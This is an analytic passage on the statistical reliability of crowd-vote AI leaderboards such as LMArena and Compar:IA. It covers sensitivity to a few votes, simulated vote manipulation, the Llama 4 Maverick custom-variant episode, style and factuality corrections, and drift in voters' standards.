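Such shifts happen partly because real models don't fit a single scale of strength. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that battles between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied, and battles between models from the same laboratory 1.12 times. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

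### Languages and tasks

A single ranking can also hide differences between groups of visitors. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used the conversations that LMArena (2025) released that July, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking and nearly 400 separate ones, for each language, language family, task and combination of these with at least 50 votes. The top five models in the global ranking shifted by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok-4, one of the five, came last in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings by task alone were much closer to the global one.

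Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading, but several of their numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. This would happen if the stronger model in a typical pair won 64% of the time, so the figure mostly shows that the models are close. They also found that five rankings together "covered" 96% of votes, against 21% for the global ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it with enough confidence. By that standard, two rankings with widely spaced scores would cover every vote if one were the exact reverse of the other.

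The size of the groups is also a problem, because fifty votes are too few to rank 52 models. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. In a small group, some models win or lose every battle, and the fit then pushes their scores towards infinity. This could explain much of the very wide spread of scores within languages, which the researchers interpret as agreement among voters. Randomly chosen groups showed much less spread, so some of the language effect is probably real. Testing the rankings on votes left out of the fit would show how much. Meanwhile, someone choosing a model for work in Chinese would do better to consult Arena's Chinese leaderboard than the global one.

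### A handful of votes

First place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that deleting two votes, 0.003% of the data, moved GPT-4-0125-preview past GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, and such upsets affect a model's score the most.

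Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended this work to other changes. They estimated how much each vote changed the gap between two models, altered the most influential votes first, and refitted the ranking. In their set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes or deleting five was enough to change the leader. Thirty changes chosen at random hardly affected the order.

These results are less alarming than they sound. Models in this set had about 1,800 battles each on average, so reversing one vote between equally rated models moves a score by about 0.4 points. If three reversals were enough, the top two models were probably only a point or two apart, while the margin of error for each was around 16 points. A reader could already have seen from Arena's confidence intervals that the two were too close to separate. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower model to rise above the upper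 one's confidence interval, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. The number was still small, though. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one.

Deliberate manipulation can exploit the same sensitivity. Fleisig and colleagues simulated it on their set of public votes rather than on the live site. With up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about a tenth of the data, they could raise some models by as many as 20 places. Honest votes on a skewed choice of prompts raised models by up to 15 places, and so did adding copies of other providers' models. The result for skewed prompts may be inflated, because the researchers picked each model's best language from about 40, some with as few as 20 battles, and then duplicated those battles, which multiplied the effect of any lucky wins.

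The number of votes needed is roughly proportional to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and a tenth of that is about 500,000. Its code and search leaderboards are easier targets because they have closer to 100,000 votes in total. Arena already limits votes per internet address and screens for bots, but neither measure stops honest votes on skewed prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight. They also tested a version of the Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain stayed at just under three places.

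## Whether votes measure capability or style

### The Llama 4 Maverick affair

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta did not release that version, which it developed during the same months that it had 27 private variants on the site.

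Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that people who tried the released Maverick found that it behaved very differently from the Arena version, even with Meta's recommended settings. The Arena version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles so the public could see the difference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organizers said that Meta had misread what they expected of providers and should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. They promised to update their policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible, and they added the released version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

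A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the one it entered in Arena was optimized for chat. The Verge noted, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, that entering it did not explicitly break Arena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions and blamed uneven quality on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly. Faulty setups could explain why the released model's quality varied between services, but not the score of 1417, which Meta had credited to a different version.

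In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, added that LeCun had recently said he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. His account may therefore be second-hand, and he was leaving to start a rival company. On Arena, though, his account matches Meta's own announcement.

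Meta's experimental version ranked second and its released version 32nd, which shows that a rank applies to only one version of a model and that customizing a model for human preference can raise it by about thirty places. The gap does not prove that the customization changed only the model's style. When Arena adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so those two features explain little of the gap. Emojis, a warmer tone or better answers could explain the rest, but outsiders cannot check because Meta has not released the experimental version.

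The released Maverick's 32nd place does not prove that it was weak. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated it level with GPT-4o. The Decoder also noted that that week's Arena ranking put the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though score differences were often marginal. Maverick did do badly on a test of long stories. At 120,000 tokens (word fragments), it answered 28% of questions correctly, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Visitors to Arena mostly ask one question and vote, so they would rarely come across that weakness.

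### What voters can and cannot judge

The case for votes is that visitors judge answers to their own questions. When someone asks for a wedding speech or an explanation of a tax form, their own judgment is a better test of whether the result is useful than any answer key. Presentation is part of the quality of such answers, because a well-organized explanation is easier to follow than a correct but shapeless one, and a friendly tone can matter to a person asking for advice. Arena itself argues that it is not wrong to reward style, since communicating well is essential in chat. The usual substitute for human voters is an AI judge, but Arena reported in September 2026 that such judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

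The argument against votes as a measure of capability is that people can't reward an answer for being right if they don't know that it is. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate answers with planted flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Surge AI went further and said the leaderboard rewards superficiality. The company sells human-labelled data and expert evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the voter chose an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, over an answer that pointed out the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular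 one 117.

Such examples show that wrong answers can win, but Surge AI's 52% is hard to accept as a general error rate. If voters chose by tossing a coin, a reviewer who always picked a side would disagree with about half the votes. The figure would therefore mean that voters did no better than chance, whereas the graduate students in Arena's founding study agreed with them in most cases. The reviewed votes may have been unusually close or contested, or the reviewers may have applied a different standard from the voters.

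Arena has since measured the problem on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it acknowledged that voters may miss factual errors, because checking claims by hand is slow, and introduced a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. For a sample of battles, an AI system splits each answer into individual claims, discards those that can't be checked on the web, and searches for evidence on the rest. The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins the factual comparison. Arena then fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual results together, giving the factual results a weight of 25%. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one.

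The system has labelled more than two million claims. Answers on the text leaderboard averaged five claims each, and the system judged 87% of claims to be true. That leaves roughly two false claims for every three answers, though some of those will be the system's own mistakes. Models' scores from votes had a weak positive correlation with their scores for factuality, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Nearly every provider's models have become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more factual.

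This is the best evidence that votes don't always track accuracy, though the factual score doesn't measure capability either. A model can score well by saying little, and the score doesn't reflect whether an answer solves the visitor's problem. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the new ranking is an optional setting, so the leaderboard most people see still relies on voters to judge facts.

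### How style control works

Arena's older remedy is style control, the adjustment that moved the experimental Maverick from second to fifth. It tries to estimate how strongly the appearance of answers, rather than their content, correlates with winning. LMSYS introduced it in *Does style matter?* (August 2024), which set out to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

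The program first counts four things in every answer: its length in tokens, its headers, its passages in bold and its lists. For each of the four, it then works out the relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

z = (count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

Dividing by the sum keeps the differences in proportion. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and z is 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and z is 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. The program rescales these differences to a common spread and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula, each with a coefficient γ:

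P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Finally, it finds the strengths ξ and coefficients γ that together make the recorded votes most probable, and ranks the models by ξ alone.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with about 43 points on Arena's scale (0.249 × 173.7). Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed first.

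The correction could be wrong even though its result seemed plausible to people who already thought Claude deserved a higher place. Suppose two models are equally rated, but one usually writes answers a standard deviation longer and wins 56% of their battles. Voters may prefer its answers simply because they are longer, or because they contain a step or a warning that the shorter ones leave out. The lengths and votes are the same in either case, so the regression finds the same coefficient and removes the same 43 points. This removes a bias if voters were rewarding length itself, but it penalizes the model for being thorough if they were rewarding the extra content.

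LMSYS recognized this problem and gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. More votes would only make the estimate of the coefficient more precise. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment in which voters see the same content with different formatting, or with padding that adds no information. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running such randomized trials.

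Style control corrects only for the features it measures. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added two more, the number of emojis in each answer and the answer's tone, as classified by an AI model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking once the formula accounted for this. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to insult them.

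Arena later made style control the default. According to the changelog, it returned to the plain Bradley-Terry fit in August 2025 for its new search leaderboard, where it had noticed that style affected votes differently. In May 2026, after it began to count battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, adding a term to the formula for each. Voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, since the side of the screen an answer appears on has nothing to do with its quality.

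### A test on French votes

The most detailed check on style control uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024 and that works much as Arena does. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, covering 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed each answer as it stood when the visitor voted, and measured its vocabulary and sentences as well as its length and formatting.

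When the formula included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning. Adding length and language reduced the figure to 11.0%, because long answers tend to contain more bold text and the formula now attributed part of the association to length. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. The measure of variety was the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the length of the answer. A higher share could reflect better writing, but also technical terms in a more specific answer.

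These effects are small for a single vote. Between two equally good models, 11.0% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and 16.8% higher odds raise it to 53.9%. But models differ consistently in how they write and their scores are close together, so the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

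To check whether the adjusted rankings were better, Zilinskas and colleagues then compared them with benchmarks that involve no votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking and the benchmark put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
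| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The raw votes agree fairly well with the two benchmarks that cover the most models, so they carry information about capability. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation in all seven rows, and the full adjustment lowered it in six. If good presentation only distracted voters from substance, these adjustments should have raised the correlation. But none of the changes is statistically significant, and the seven rows share many models, so they provide weaker evidence than seven separate tests would. GPT-5.3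 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most on the public leaderboard, are missing from the Epoch index, so it can't be used to check their corrections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the index, about 15 points above the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. French voters ranked it ten places below Flash, and style control widened the gap to 15 places.

The study also found that length was much more strongly associated with winning in battles between short answers than between long ones. An extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning between short answers and 6.3% higher odds between long ones. This would be expected if voters reward completeness, since a very short answer is more likely to lack something. But it could also be because the same number of extra words is a bigger proportional change to a short answer, so the finding doesn't settle why style is associated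 with winning.

Bold text, on the other hand, seems to have a more superficial appeal. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked several, while the figure for vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps visitors rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and that they randomly vary the formatting of identical answers to measure its effect on votes.

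### Voters who grew harder to please

The growing share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models suggested that voters' standards can also change while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues looked for other causes, but the rise persisted when they allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and when they kept only easy English questions.

Voters became harsher over time. Among those who returned over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Returning voters were identified by a code derived from their network address. Newcomers were harsher too, from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge a model against the best they have come to expect from AI in general. It is impossible to tell from the votes whether visitors were demanding better answers or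 had become quicker to spot flaws.

The share of "both are bad" votes did not reflect the progress of AI. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the average model in the later battles would have been expected to score about 78% against the average model in the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues show that a platform can correct for this by keeping some unchanged models in its battles. When they estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in a model's "both are bad" share fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

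Scores can change even when choices between two answers hold steady, as they did in 2024, if the formula counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models always takes two thirds of the votes with a winner, and these votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about as much as they did in 2024. The gap between the two models' scores would shrink from about 83 points to 66, though neither model had changed.
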